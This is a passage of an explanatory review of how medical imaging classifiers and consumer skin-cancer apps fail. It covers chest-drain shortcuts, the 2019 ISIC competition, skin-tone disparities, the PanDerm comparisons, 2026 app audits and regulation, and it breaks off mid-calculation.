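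Matching and subgroup analysis can identify the cause, but only if someone has recorded the right feature. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched on age and sex alone, they would have found no problem with a network that was relying on other clues. Matching can also miss a weakness unrelated to confounding, such as the Adelaide network's poor performance on subtle fractures.

Subgroup results are easy to misread because the groups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, criticises the usual practice of treating race, age and imaging features as independent. It found that architectural distortion, a type of abnormality, made a missed finding more likely even after accounting for age, race and breast density. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns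 that a gap between groups of patients may only reflect different diseases in each group. To address this, it matches the groups by sampling the same mix of findings and labels for each.

### Whether pretrained models escape the problem

Most of these networks had first been trained on everyday photographs. Newer models learn first from large collections of medical images and text, which might teach them to recognize a collapsed lung before they are trained on a biased dataset. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, MedCLIP, which had learned from chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 simple classifiers, called linear probes, at successive depths. They trained the probes to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays.

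The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a gap of 0.03 compared with 0.17 in the 2019 study. The two gaps may not be comparable, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without a collapsed lung by whether they contained a drain. Within each of their groups, the drain can't help separate sick patients from healthy ones, so the hypothetical drain-only program would show no gap.

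The evidence for a shortcut comes mainly from the probes' confidence, or how far their scores were from 0.5. Confidence on the different groups of X-rays began to diverge at the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks. Earlier researchers had found a similar late change when they added a red square to images as an artificial shortcut, whereas noise spread over the whole image had an effect in earlier layers. This resemblance suggests a shortcut, but real signs of disease might also emerge late, and the confidence measure does not show whether a drain raised or lowered a score.

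The probes were overconfident, but that is not specific evidence of a shortcut either. A difference in prevalence can cause miscalibration by itself, and 3.1% of the training X-rays showed a collapsed lung, compared with 10.4% of the test X-rays.

The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had supplied them for the X-rays without a collapsed lung, and it marked 46% of those in the test set as having a drain. The researchers looked at five images and found a drain in three that the program had labelled as having none. Errors like these would tend to hide a real difference between the groups. The team also found a blank grey image in the NIH collection. PadChest, the Spanish collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used, contained a skull X-ray with labels for lung disease.

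Other evidence suggests that pretraining does not solve the problem. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which six models of the same general type all did better on X-rays with drains. *RoentMod* used a generator to add a single disease to X-rays with no abnormal findings, and existing models, including foundation models, then gave higher scores for other diseases as well. The generator may have caused some of these increases by changing more than the researchers intended. But broad training does not stop a network from relying on drains if they predict the label in the images used to train its final layer.

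## Tests on other clinics, cameras and patient groups

Installing a finished classifier in a hospital changes several things at once, whereas the experiments on ink, scale bars and chest drains changed one feature at a time. The hospital's cameras may differ from those that took the training images, and some of its patients will have diseases that the developers left out. The patients may also differ in skin tone or age, and more of their cases may be hard for anyone to diagnose. Each of these differences needs its own remedy, since a better camera won't help a network recognise eczema if it wasn't trained on it. Many external tests, including the one of Han's network on 100 cancers, can't show which difference caused the errors, though a few larger tests partly separate them.

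### The 2019 ISIC competition

Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results of the 2019 ISIC competition in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). Contestants received 25,331 dermoscopic images of eight skin diseases. The images came from the HAM10000 collection, which the competition attributed to Vienna, and from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. Sixty-four teams then ran 129 programs on 8,238 new images, mostly from the same two sources.

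The organisers scored the programs by balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each disease, averaged over the diseases. A rare tumour therefore counts as much as the common mole. The best program scored 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Its mean AUC fell much less, from 0.981 to 0.907.

The Barcelona test included a ninth category for diseases absent from training. The median scores of all the programs show how much of the fall came from these diseases.

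| Test images | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vienna | 68% |
| Barcelona, only the eight diseases in the training data | 49% |
| Barcelona, with the untrained diseases | 42% |

Diseases the programs weren't trained on account for the last seven points of the drop, mostly because of how the average is calculated. If a program gets nothing right in an added ninth category, its average would fall by a ninth, from 49% to about 44%.

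Barcelona had also supplied training images, so an unfamiliar hospital can't explain the other 19 points. The remaining explanations are the difficulty of the cases and the quality of the pictures. Combalia and colleagues had designed the Barcelona collection to resemble clinical work more closely than HAM10000 does. The fall also varied by diagnosis. The 25 leading programs recognised 70% of the Barcelona melanomas, about the same as in most of the Vienna collection. But they recognised only 42% of the Barcelona benign keratoses (harmless rough or waxy growths), compared with at least 75% from every source within the Vienna collection.

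Much of the difficulty came from unusual-looking lesions. The same 25 programs correctly classified 71% of pigmented melanomas but 46% of those without pigment, which they often misclassified as basal cell carcinomas. They correctly classified 83% of pigmented moles but 35% of those without pigment. HAM10000 had excluded lesions without pigment, so testing on it alone could not have revealed this weakness.

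The leading programs seem to have learned a shortcut like the hospital one that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays. They recognised 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas in the part of the Vienna collection that came from MoleMax, a digital imaging system doctors used to monitor patients with many moles. Combalia and colleagues think this reflects the mix of diagnoses in each source. If nearly every MoleMax image in the training data shows a harmless mole, a program lowers its training error by calling them all moles. The test probably contained very few MoleMax melanomas, so missing them all is weak evidence by itself, but the errors matter because the monitoring is meant to find melanomas.

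In the competition, the leading programs recognised 53% of the melanomas in pictures with pen marks and 71% of those in pictures without, whereas Winkler's team had found that pen marks made a network flag more lesions. But the competition's marked and unmarked pictures showed different lesions, and the marked ones may have been harder to diagnose, so Winkler's paired photographs are much better evidence about the effect of ink.

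### Diseases that the programs had never seen

The ninth category contained scars, eczema, psoriasis, infections and other conditions missing from the training images. The organisers told the contestants that such images would appear and that programs should label them as unfamiliar. The 25 leading programs did so 11% of the time on average, the same rate as random guessing among nine answers. The winning team had gathered extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to train its program for this category, but the program identified only 1.6% of the unfamiliar images.

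This is difficult because a standard classifier always gives one of the eight known diseases the highest score, even when the picture shows eczema. A developer can have the program decline to classify an image when the highest score is low, but that works only if unfamiliar images produce low scores. Young and colleagues had found that their network gave unfamiliar growths scores as high as those it gave real melanomas.

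The leading programs classified 47% of the unfamiliar images as cancer, including 32% as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suggest that colour was the reason, because basal cell carcinomas are pink, like most scars and inflamed patches. If a clinic sent every patient with a cancer result for biopsy, nearly half of the patients with these mostly benign conditions would have an unnecessary biopsy.

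Eighteen dermatologists classified 1,269 of the test images in rounds of 30, choosing from the same nine answers. They averaged 15.7 correct answers per round, compared with 19.0 for the best program. The three leading programs also did better on melanomas (70% against 62%) and moles (76% against 56%). The dermatologists were slightly ahead of the three leaders on benign keratoses, squamous cell carcinomas and vascular lesions, and well ahead of the average program on squamous cell carcinomas (65% against 31%) and vascular lesions (83% against 46%). They clearly beat both the leaders and the average program only on unfamiliar diseases, where the right answer was "none of the above". They chose it 26% of the time, compared with 6% for the average program and 1% for the three leaders. Even 26% is poor, but a doctor would normally recognise and name a disease such as psoriasis rather than answer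 "none of the above".

The programs' lead depends heavily on how many unfamiliar cases a test contains. Each round had five such cases among its 30 images. A general practice would see a far higher proportion of rashes and infections, so the lead would shrink or disappear in that setting.

### Measuring the difference between collections

A fall in accuracy shows that something has changed, but not how much the new images differ from the old ones. Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that difference directly in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*. They took images of melanomas and moles from HAM10000, Barcelona and Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and divided each collection by patient age and body part. Their reference group was HAM10000 patients over 30 with lesions on the trunk or limbs.

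One of their measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares how often each pixel value occurs in two images. If *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *M* is their average, it equals

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over all the pixel values. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the pixels in one image are dark and 20% are light, and the other image has the reverse. The divergence is then about 0.28. A change of lamp could produce that difference without any change in the skin. The researchers therefore also compared the values that a pretrained network calculates from each image, which depend more on shapes and textures.

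Both measures clearly separated the hospitals, and Barcelona was further from the reference group than New York. Differences by age and body site within HAM10000 were smaller. Groups that differed in both hospital and patient characteristics were furthest from the reference group.

The evidence does not establish that equipment matters more than patients. Fogelberg and colleagues call the differences between hospitals "technical", and they found differences in brightness, contrast, colour and blur. But the collections do not record which camera took each picture, and hospitals also differ in whom they treat and which lesions they photograph. *Skin Deep Unlearning* cites better evidence for a camera effect, an earlier study in which networks could easily tell camera models apart, but that study shows only that a network could use the camera as a cue.

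Melanoma appeared in 10% of the images from the reference patients and 41% of those from the same kind of patient in Barcelona. On the palms and soles, melanomas made up 15 of 218 images in HAM10000 and 192 of 297 in Barcelona. Biology can't explain a ninefold difference in melanoma's share of images at the same body site, so the difference must come mostly from which lesions each hospital photographed and kept. A network trained only on HAM10000 would learn that a dark spot on the sole is almost always harmless.

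The researchers also trained a network on the reference group and tested it on the ten others, with and without a technique that uses unlabelled images from the new group to make the network's internal values similar for both groups. The technique improved the AUC in eight of the ten. The exceptions were the groups of young patients in HAM10000 and in New York, which had only 25 and 37 melanomas. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) later compared eight such techniques on the same groups. All eight helped in most groups, but the results were less consistent in groups with few images or a low proportion of melanomas.

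Phone cameras vary more than dermoscopes do. *DermAI* (2025), which tested networks across three collections of skin images, concluded that models with this weakness "cannot be fully trusted in real-world clinical use". The paper also introduces a system for collecting better phone images, so the system's developers had a reason to stress the problem.

### Light and dark skin

Comparing a classifier's accuracy across skin tones is harder than comparing it across hospitals, because patients with light and dark skin often differ in their diseases too. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to account for this by matching patients. Their collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, contains 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020.

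For each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same biopsy diagnosis. The two patients had to be the same sex and within ten years of each other in age. Their diagnoses had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. Where no exact match existed, the researchers accepted a similar diagnosis. This produced 207 photographs of dark skin, 48 of them malignant, and 208 of light skin, 49 of them malignant. The researchers did not match the other 241 photographs, which showed types III and IV.

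The team tested three programs. ModelDerm came from Han's group in Seoul. DeepDerm was a reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford network, using similar data and settings. The third was a network the team had trained on HAM10000. Three dermatologists also judged every photograph as benign or malignant. The table gives the AUC for separating benign from malignant lesions, with light skin first in each pair.

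| | Earlier tests | All 656 photographs | Light / dark skin | Light / dark skin, common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 |
| Three dermatologists | – | 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

The largest falls in the table have little to do with skin tone. On light skin alone, ModelDerm's AUC dropped from at least 0.93 to 0.64. Every lesion in the collection had looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so the easy benign cases were missing. The HAM10000 network was also tested on ordinary photographs after training only on dermoscopic images. It had the best AUC of the three programs, but at the threshold from its original test it caught just 6% of the cancers and cleared 99% of the benign lesions. A clinic that chose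 it for its AUC and kept that threshold would have missed nearly every cancer.

All three programs did worse on dark skin. For each program, the 95% confidence intervals for the light-skin and dark-skin AUCs overlap. The programs were also tested on the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would be. The differences in sensitivity are clearer. DeepDerm detected 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 20 on light skin and 6 on dark skin.

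DeepDerm also correctly classified more of the benign lesions on dark skin, 68% compared with 38% on light skin. It evidently gave lower scores to lesions on dark skin whether or not they were malignant. A lower threshold for dark skin would have caught more cancers, but DeepDerm's AUC for that group was 0.50, so it would have done no better than picking patients at random.

The matching had a gap that makes these results harder to interpret. It kept the numbers of benign and malignant lesions nearly equal but not the numbers of common and rare cancers. On light skin, 42 of the 49 cancers were common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. On dark skin, only 16 of the 48 were, and the rest included rarities such as cutaneous lymphoma. Suppose a program catches half of all common cancers and a tenth of all rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. Its sensitivity would be

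(42 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.1) ÷ 49 ≈ 44% on light skin, and

(16 × 0.5 + 32 × 0.1) ÷ 48 ≈ 23% on dark skin.

A gap of 21 points would appear although skin tone had no effect at all.

Rare diseases account for much of ModelDerm's gap between light and dark skin, but DeepDerm probably had a real weakness with dark skin. When only common diseases are counted, ModelDerm's difference in AUC disappears, and its remaining difference in sensitivity (45% against 25%) could be chance. DeepDerm still detected 71% of the common cancers on light skin and 31% on dark skin, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Daneshjou and colleagues note that ModelDerm was trained on images of both white and Asian patients, and the other two models mainly on images of white patients.

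The dermatologists showed a similar pattern, with a lower AUC on dark skin overall but an equal AUC for common diseases. The preprint's text gives their sensitivity on all the cancers as 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin, but a table gives 84% and 40%. The table is probably right, because the very small *p*-value reported fits the larger difference but not the smaller one. If developers use dermatologists' opinions of photographs as training labels, they will mislabel a larger share of cancers on dark skin than on light skin, and a network will learn those mistakes.

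In the same study, DeepDerm, the reconstruction of the Stanford network, was wrong somewhat more often on photographs with rulers or markings (a correlation of −0.20). The other two programs showed no such pattern. The markings can't explain DeepDerm's poor results on dark skin, because those photographs had fewer of them.

### What retraining on diverse images achieved

Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network further on 60% of the new photographs, used 20% to choose the best version, and tested on the rest. They repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Both networks now did at least as well as the dermatologists on dark skin.

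About 390 photographs were therefore enough to close the gap, which suggests that the networks had lacked suitable examples and that the task is possible on dark skin. Three training methods meant to make networks more robust had not closed DeepDerm's gap when the researchers applied them to its original training images. Those methods can rebalance existing examples but can't add missing ones.

However, the retrained networks were tested on photographs from the same clinics and the same kind of phone as their new training photographs, so some of the improvement must come from learning features specific to Stanford's pictures and its mix of diseases. Each division of the photographs also left only about ten cancers on dark skin for testing. Repeating the division 20 times reduces the effect of chance in how the photographs were divided, but it adds no new patients. These tests don't show whether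 the networks would be equally accurate on light and dark skin at another hospital.

### Small groups and the Fitzpatrick scale

Even a collection built for the purpose has few cases in each subgroup. ModelDerm caught 4 of the 16 common cancers on dark skin, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 50%, so the true figure could be well below the 45% for light skin or slightly above it. Dividing the cases further by sex, or into melanomas and carcinomas, would leave only a handful in each group. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* recommends choosing subgroups in advance and reporting the uncertainty for each. Otherwise, a developer can divide the patients in many ways and find an alarming or reassuring result by chance.

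The Fitzpatrick scale adds another uncertainty. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, points out that it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone. The review also cites work that questions whether different raters, or the same rater twice, would assign the same type. Daneshjou and colleagues were more careful than most, using notes from in-person visits as well as the photographs, and their two dermatologists disagreed with the clinic's notes in under 1% of cases. But even with consistent labels, types V and VI together cover a wide range of skin tones, so a program could fail on the darkest skin while its average for the combined group looked acceptable.

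Errors in skin-type labels usually hide differences in accuracy between groups. If some patients with medium skin end up in the dark-skin group, that group's average accuracy moves towards everyone else's. A study that finds no difference between Fitzpatrick types is therefore weaker evidence of equal performance than it seems, especially if the labels come from photographs taken under unknown lighting. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be lower in types IV to VI despite this problem.

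### Race in X-rays, and fairness at a second hospital

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and several other kinds of scan. Few people had expected this, because X-rays do not show skin tone as photographs of moles do. The networks could still identify race at other hospitals and on heavily degraded images, and differences in body mass or disease did not explain the result. Race in these records is a social category, so the networks must have detected something that goes with it, but the researchers could not establish what.

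A diagnostic network's ability to recognise race, like its ability to recognise hospitals, doesn't prove that it uses that information to make a diagnosis. But leaving race out of the data won't prevent a network from using it. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* also reports that chest X-ray studies have repeatedly found differences between groups in sensitivity and missed disease.

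Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that networks which encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Training methods that discouraged this encoding could produce networks with small gaps and good accuracy on patients from the original source. However, the networks that were fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest at other hospitals.

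An invented example shows how that can happen. At one hospital, a network gives cancers in group A scores that are 10 points too low, because most of those patients are imaged on an older machine. The developers add 10 points to every score in group A, and the network now misses the same share of cancers in both groups. A second hospital uses one machine for everyone. Group A's scores are not too low there, so the extra 10 points give healthy patients in group A more false alarms than other healthy patients. The correction was meant for the older machine but was applied by patient group. A hospital therefore has to check error rates by group on its own patients, even if the developer has already done so elsewhere.

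### Newer models on everyday cases

DeepDerm and the 2019 competition programs belong to an older generation of networks. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot and colleagues, 2026) compared a network of that generation with two versions of the foundation model PanDerm. The test had 1,117 cases, each with at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscopic image and some patient details. The researchers deliberately included rare and atypical tumours and kept pictures of uneven quality. A total of 652 physicians judged random sets of 100 cases.

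| | Correct diagnosis among nine categories |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under a year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details added | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over ten years of experience | 74.2% |

The image-only PanDerm scored 15.5 points higher than the older network on the same cases. It did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience and scored two points below the most experienced group.

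The result looks quite different when the only question is whether a lesion is benign or malignant. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.82 for the image-only model and 0.65 for the physicians. With two categories, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. This comparison favours the model because confusing one cancer with another, or one harmless growth with another, no longer counts as a mistake, and because the model correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians.

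If the model's specificity was 94% and the average of its sensitivity and specificity was 82%, its sensitivity was about 70%, so it missed roughly three cancers in ten. According to *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026), the physicians accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. That seems true of the most experienced physicians, who had the highest sensitivity. It fits the average physician less well, since the same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 65%, lower than the model's, if both published figures describe the same readers.

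Balanced accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight when there are as many cancers as benign lesions, but few patients would consider them equally bad. Suppose an expert with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 60% sees 1,000 lesions, 100 of them cancers. The expert's balanced accuracy is 0.73, below the model's 0.82. But the expert misses 15 cancers and the model misses 30, although the expert also raises 306 more false alarms. The expert is the better choice for anyone who thinks missing a cancer is worse than about 20 unnecessary biopsies.

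The model ranked the lesions better than the physicians did, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.78 for their combined judgement, so its advantage didn't come only from its choice of threshold. At a lower threshold, it might have matched the experts' sensitivity and still raised fewer false alarms. A fair test would require choosing that threshold before evaluating the model on new patients.

PanDerm's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when ordinary photographs and patient details were added, although doctors benefit from the same kind of information. Anriot and colleagues suspect dataset shift, because the model had trained on close-up photographs and the test contained more distant ones. If so, training on over 2 million images had not removed the model's sensitivity to camera distance. The cancers that both versions missed also seemed to be disproportionately on the hands and feet, which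 the researchers link to a shortage of such melanomas in public collections. Fogelberg and colleagues had counted only 15 melanomas of the palms and soles in their HAM10000 group.

PanDerm's developers had reported better figures in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*. The model diagnosed 81% of lesions correctly on images from the 2018 ISIC competition, and its suggestions raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. That test had seven categories of pigmented lesion, while Anriot's had nine categories and included more unusual tumours, so the lower score of 72.2% in Anriot's test probably reflects harder cases more than any fault that appeared between the two studies. PanDerm also beat three other pretrained models at diagnosing melanoma on images from each of seven outside centres. In another test, on repeated images of the same lesions, it identified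 69 of 89 melanomas in the first image, compared with 29 for the human reviewers.

The evidence on patient groups is more limited. PanDerm's developers found similar accuracy across skin tones, but they acknowledge that they mainly measured overall accuracy, not accuracy for each disease. A model that recognises harmless conditions equally well in two groups could have similar overall accuracy in both while missing more melanomas in one. Their tests covered about 200 of the more than 1,000 known skin conditions. Anriot's study can't show whether accuracy varies with skin tone either, because its patients were mostly of European origin and few had dark skin.

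## Audits of skin-cancer apps sold to the public

The makers of phone apps meant to check moles for cancer publish little evidence, so outside researchers audit the apps by uploading photographs of lesions with known diagnoses and recording the results. In the newest audit, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, Elizabeth Zhang of Northwestern University and her colleagues tested ten apps on photographs from 193 patients, each with one biopsied lesion. Of these lesions, 110 were benign and 83 were cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas.

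Zhang and colleagues set their own targets for the apps, which no regulator requires. An app had to flag at least 90% of the cancers and precancers (sensitivity) and clear at least 80% of the benign lesions (specificity). According to HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026), sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80.0%. Two apps met the sensitivity target, one met the specificity target, and none met both. The least sensitive app missed 48 of the 83 cancers and precancers.

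One app missed all 20 melanomas in its test. That sample is small, but it is enough to show that the app is unfit for detecting melanoma, because an app that detected even a fifth of melanomas would have only about a 1% chance of missing all 20.

### How an app can catch every melanoma

Two other apps caught all 20 melanomas, but their specificity was only 13.9% and 14.5%. An app that flagged 90% of the photographs at random would do nearly as well, catching about 90% of the melanomas and clearing about 10% of everything else. The sensitivity and specificity of a random app always add up to about 100%, whatever share it flags. For these two apps the totals were 113.9% and 114.5%.

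Those specificities correspond to the two apps clearing 24 and 25 of the 173 lesions that were not melanomas. Of the 173, 63 were other cancers or precancers, which an app should flag, so the figures somewhat understate the apps' performance. But even if every lesion they cleared was benign, each app still flagged about 85 of the 110 benign lesions.

Clearing so few lesions also makes it easier to miss no melanomas. An app that cleared 24 of the 193 photographs at random would have about a 6% chance of clearing none of the 20 melanomas. Because the test included ten apps, a perfect score is weak evidence that an app can recognise melanoma. A warning from either app would raise the odds of melanoma by only about a sixth.

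### Limits of the 2026 audit

Trained clinic staff took the photographs, so the apps may do worse with pictures that people take at home. International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* adds that the sample had too few patients with darker skin. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the apps work equally well for these patients.

The researchers did not name the apps, and nobody has published which score belongs to which app, so consumers can't use the results to choose one. Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt?*, citing the *Washington Post*, identifies three of the ten as Piel, "Blemish Types, Skin Cancer ID" and Model Dermatol. Model Dermatol is apparently the consumer version of ModelDerm, the program from Han's group in Seoul. The market also changes quickly. Six of the 16 apps that first qualified for the audit had disappeared by April 2026.

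Cancers and precancers made up 43% of the lesions, a far higher share than among the spots people photograph at home. If an app just met both of the researchers' targets, 77% of the lesions it flagged in this collection would be cancers or precancers. That figure would fall to 8% if cancers and precancers made up only 2% of the lesions.

The benign lesions had all looked suspicious enough to biopsy, so the audit may overstate how often the apps raise false alarms over ordinary moles. The good photographs, however, may have made the apps look better at finding cancer.

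### What earlier audits found

Skin-cancer apps did poorly in audits well before neural networks became common in them. WUNC's *Skin Doctors Question Accuracy Of Apps For Cancer Risk* (2013) describes a test of four apps on photographs of 188 moles, 60 of them melanomas. Three apps used formulas to look for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour and large size, and missed about 30% of the melanomas. The fourth sent the picture to a dermatologist, who correctly identified 98% of the suspicious moles. Laura Ferris, one of the researchers, said that one app would catch a melanoma that another missed.

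Freeman and colleagues' 2020 systematic review in the *BMJ* found only nine studies, covering six apps. DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses* reports that six of the studies checked the apps against biopsies or follow-up, on 725 lesions in total. The other three compared the apps' advice with experts' advice on 407 lesions. The studies were small, and many photographs could not be assessed. Clinicians, rather than users, chose the lesions and took the photographs.

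SkinVision, an app available in Europe, Australia and New Zealand, had the best results in the review. Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and precancers, from two studies with 252 lesions. Freeman and colleagues expected the app to do worse in ordinary use. The 2026 audit did not include SkinVision.

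More favourable figures exist, but the source of the cases can inflate them. HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* reports a sensitivity of 95.1% for one app on 285 confirmed cancers and precancers, drawn partly from earlier clinical studies and partly from the app's own user database. Users are less likely to have a biopsy if the app rates their lesion as low risk, so the cancers it misses are less likely to enter such a database. Suppose an app flags 70 of 100 cancers. If 80% of the users with flagged cancers and 10% of the others later report a biopsy result, the database will contain 56 cancers that the app caught and three that it missed. The app's sensitivity will appear to be 95% when it is actually 70%.

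Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports that in 2022 a team led by the center's dermatologists tested every app they could find and measured an average accuracy of 59%. That figure depends on the mix of lesions, so it isn't comparable with the sensitivities in the other audits.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) names the products tested. Shah and Agarwal uploaded 102 photographs from Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images to three specialised apps and to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot. Half of the photographs showed cancers, and the set was split equally among three groups of skin types.

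| App | Cancers flagged (of 51) | Benign lesions flagged (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 30 | 10 |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | 26 | 20 |
| Rash ID | 22 | 18 |
| Rash Detector | 17 | 9 |

Only ChatGPT flagged cancers more often than benign lesions by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The three specialised apps cost between $5 and $10 a week, and none clearly did better than random flagging on these photographs. User ratings were a poor guide to performance, since Skin Scanner had 4.1 stars out of five. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how newer chatbots would perform.

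The four products together named the exact disease in 25% of attempts on the lightest skin types and 18% on the darkest. Each group had only 34 photographs, so this difference could be due to chance.

Shah and Agarwal then built a customised version of ChatGPT from the other 554 photographs in the collection, and it did no better than the original. Daneshjou and colleagues had greatly improved two networks with about 390 photographs from the same source. The results probably differed because OpenAI's tools for customising ChatGPT let the chatbot consult uploaded files but do not retrain the underlying network.

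These audits show that poor apps have remained on sale since 2013. Each audit used different apps and photographs, so their results can't be used to judge whether apps have improved over that time.

### Rare cancers

A person worried about a lump can't know whether the app was trained on images of the disease causing it. Steele and colleagues tested a certified app on two rare, aggressive cancers. Merkel cell carcinoma grows fast and often looks like a harmless pink or red bump, and amelanotic melanoma lacks the dark pigment that people associate with melanoma. The app rated some lesions of both kinds as low risk.

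A classifier trained on many harmless red bumps but no Merkel cell carcinomas will probably score the cancer as harmless. The leading programs in the 2019 ISIC competition made a similar error when they misclassified scars and rashes as diseases they had been trained on. The user sees "low risk" with no sign that the disease was missing from the training images. Including a few examples may not be enough, since the ISIC programs recognised fewer than half of the melanomas without pigment.

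One photograph in Shah and Agarwal's test showed dark skin with Kaposi sarcoma, a rare cancer that forms in the lining of blood vessels. Skin Scanner identified it as a bruise. ChatGPT, Rash Detector and Rash ID all identified it as discolouration left by inflammation, so a user who compared those three would have felt more confident in the wrong answer.

### Clearance, certificates and advertising claims

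Whether an app needs a regulator's clearance depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Germany's medical device regulator treats an app as a medical device once the maker gives it a medical purpose, such as detecting skin cancer. According to Berliner Zeitung, a "not a medical device" label does not exempt the maker if the advertising or instructions describe a medical use.

Makers nonetheless rely on such disclaimers. The makers of the three named apps from the 2026 audit told the *Washington Post* that their products were not meant to diagnose skin cancer. After the 2013 audit, an app maker said in Live Science's *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer* that his app looked for common symptoms of melanoma but did not make a diagnosis. Users can hardly be expected to make that distinction when an app calls itself an "AI dermatologist" and gives a verdict within seconds.

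The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not cleared any consumer app for detecting skin cancer by July 2023, according to a spokesperson cited in Medscape's *Are AI-Powered Skin-Check Tools on the Horizon?*. A later review in *JAMA Dermatology* examined 41 skin apps available in app stores at the end of that year. None had FDA approval, and FDAnews' *Dermatology Apps Inconsistent, Not FDA Approved, Says JAMA Study* reports that they lacked supporting evidence and input from dermatologists. Murad Alam, the senior author of the 2026 audit, thinks the lack of a minimum standard helps explain the poor results, because developers have little reason to aim for one.

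In 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted against the marketers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, alleging that they lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could detect melanoma. Such cases can stop a company from making a claim, but they come after people have used the app, and they don't establish how accurate it is.

European apps can carry a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the legal requirements for its stated purpose. When Freeman and colleagues wrote their review, skin-cancer apps were in class 1, the category for low-risk devices such as plasters and reading glasses. Manufacturers generally certify their own class 1 products. Newer EU rules put most diagnostic software in a higher class, where an outside body must assess it.

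A CE mark doesn't show how many cancers an app will miss. SkinScan had one, but in the only study of it that Freeman and colleagues found, it flagged none of the 15 lesions, five of which were melanomas. A study with five melanomas is too small to estimate the app's sensitivity well or to justify selling it as a cancer check.

### Where dermatologists are scarce

The strongest argument for these apps is that they could help people who would otherwise not see a clinician. The 2017 Stanford paper described the prospect of "low-cost universal access to vital diagnostic care" through billions of smartphones. An app has less to add in Germany, where public insurers pay for a skin examination every two years from the age of 35.

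A hypothetical calculation shows how much the setting matters. Suppose 1,000 people each use an app to check one lesion that worries them, and 20 of the lesions are cancers. The app has SkinVision's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 78%. Everyone the app flags sees a doctor, as does one in ten of the others, and the doctor recognises every cancer.

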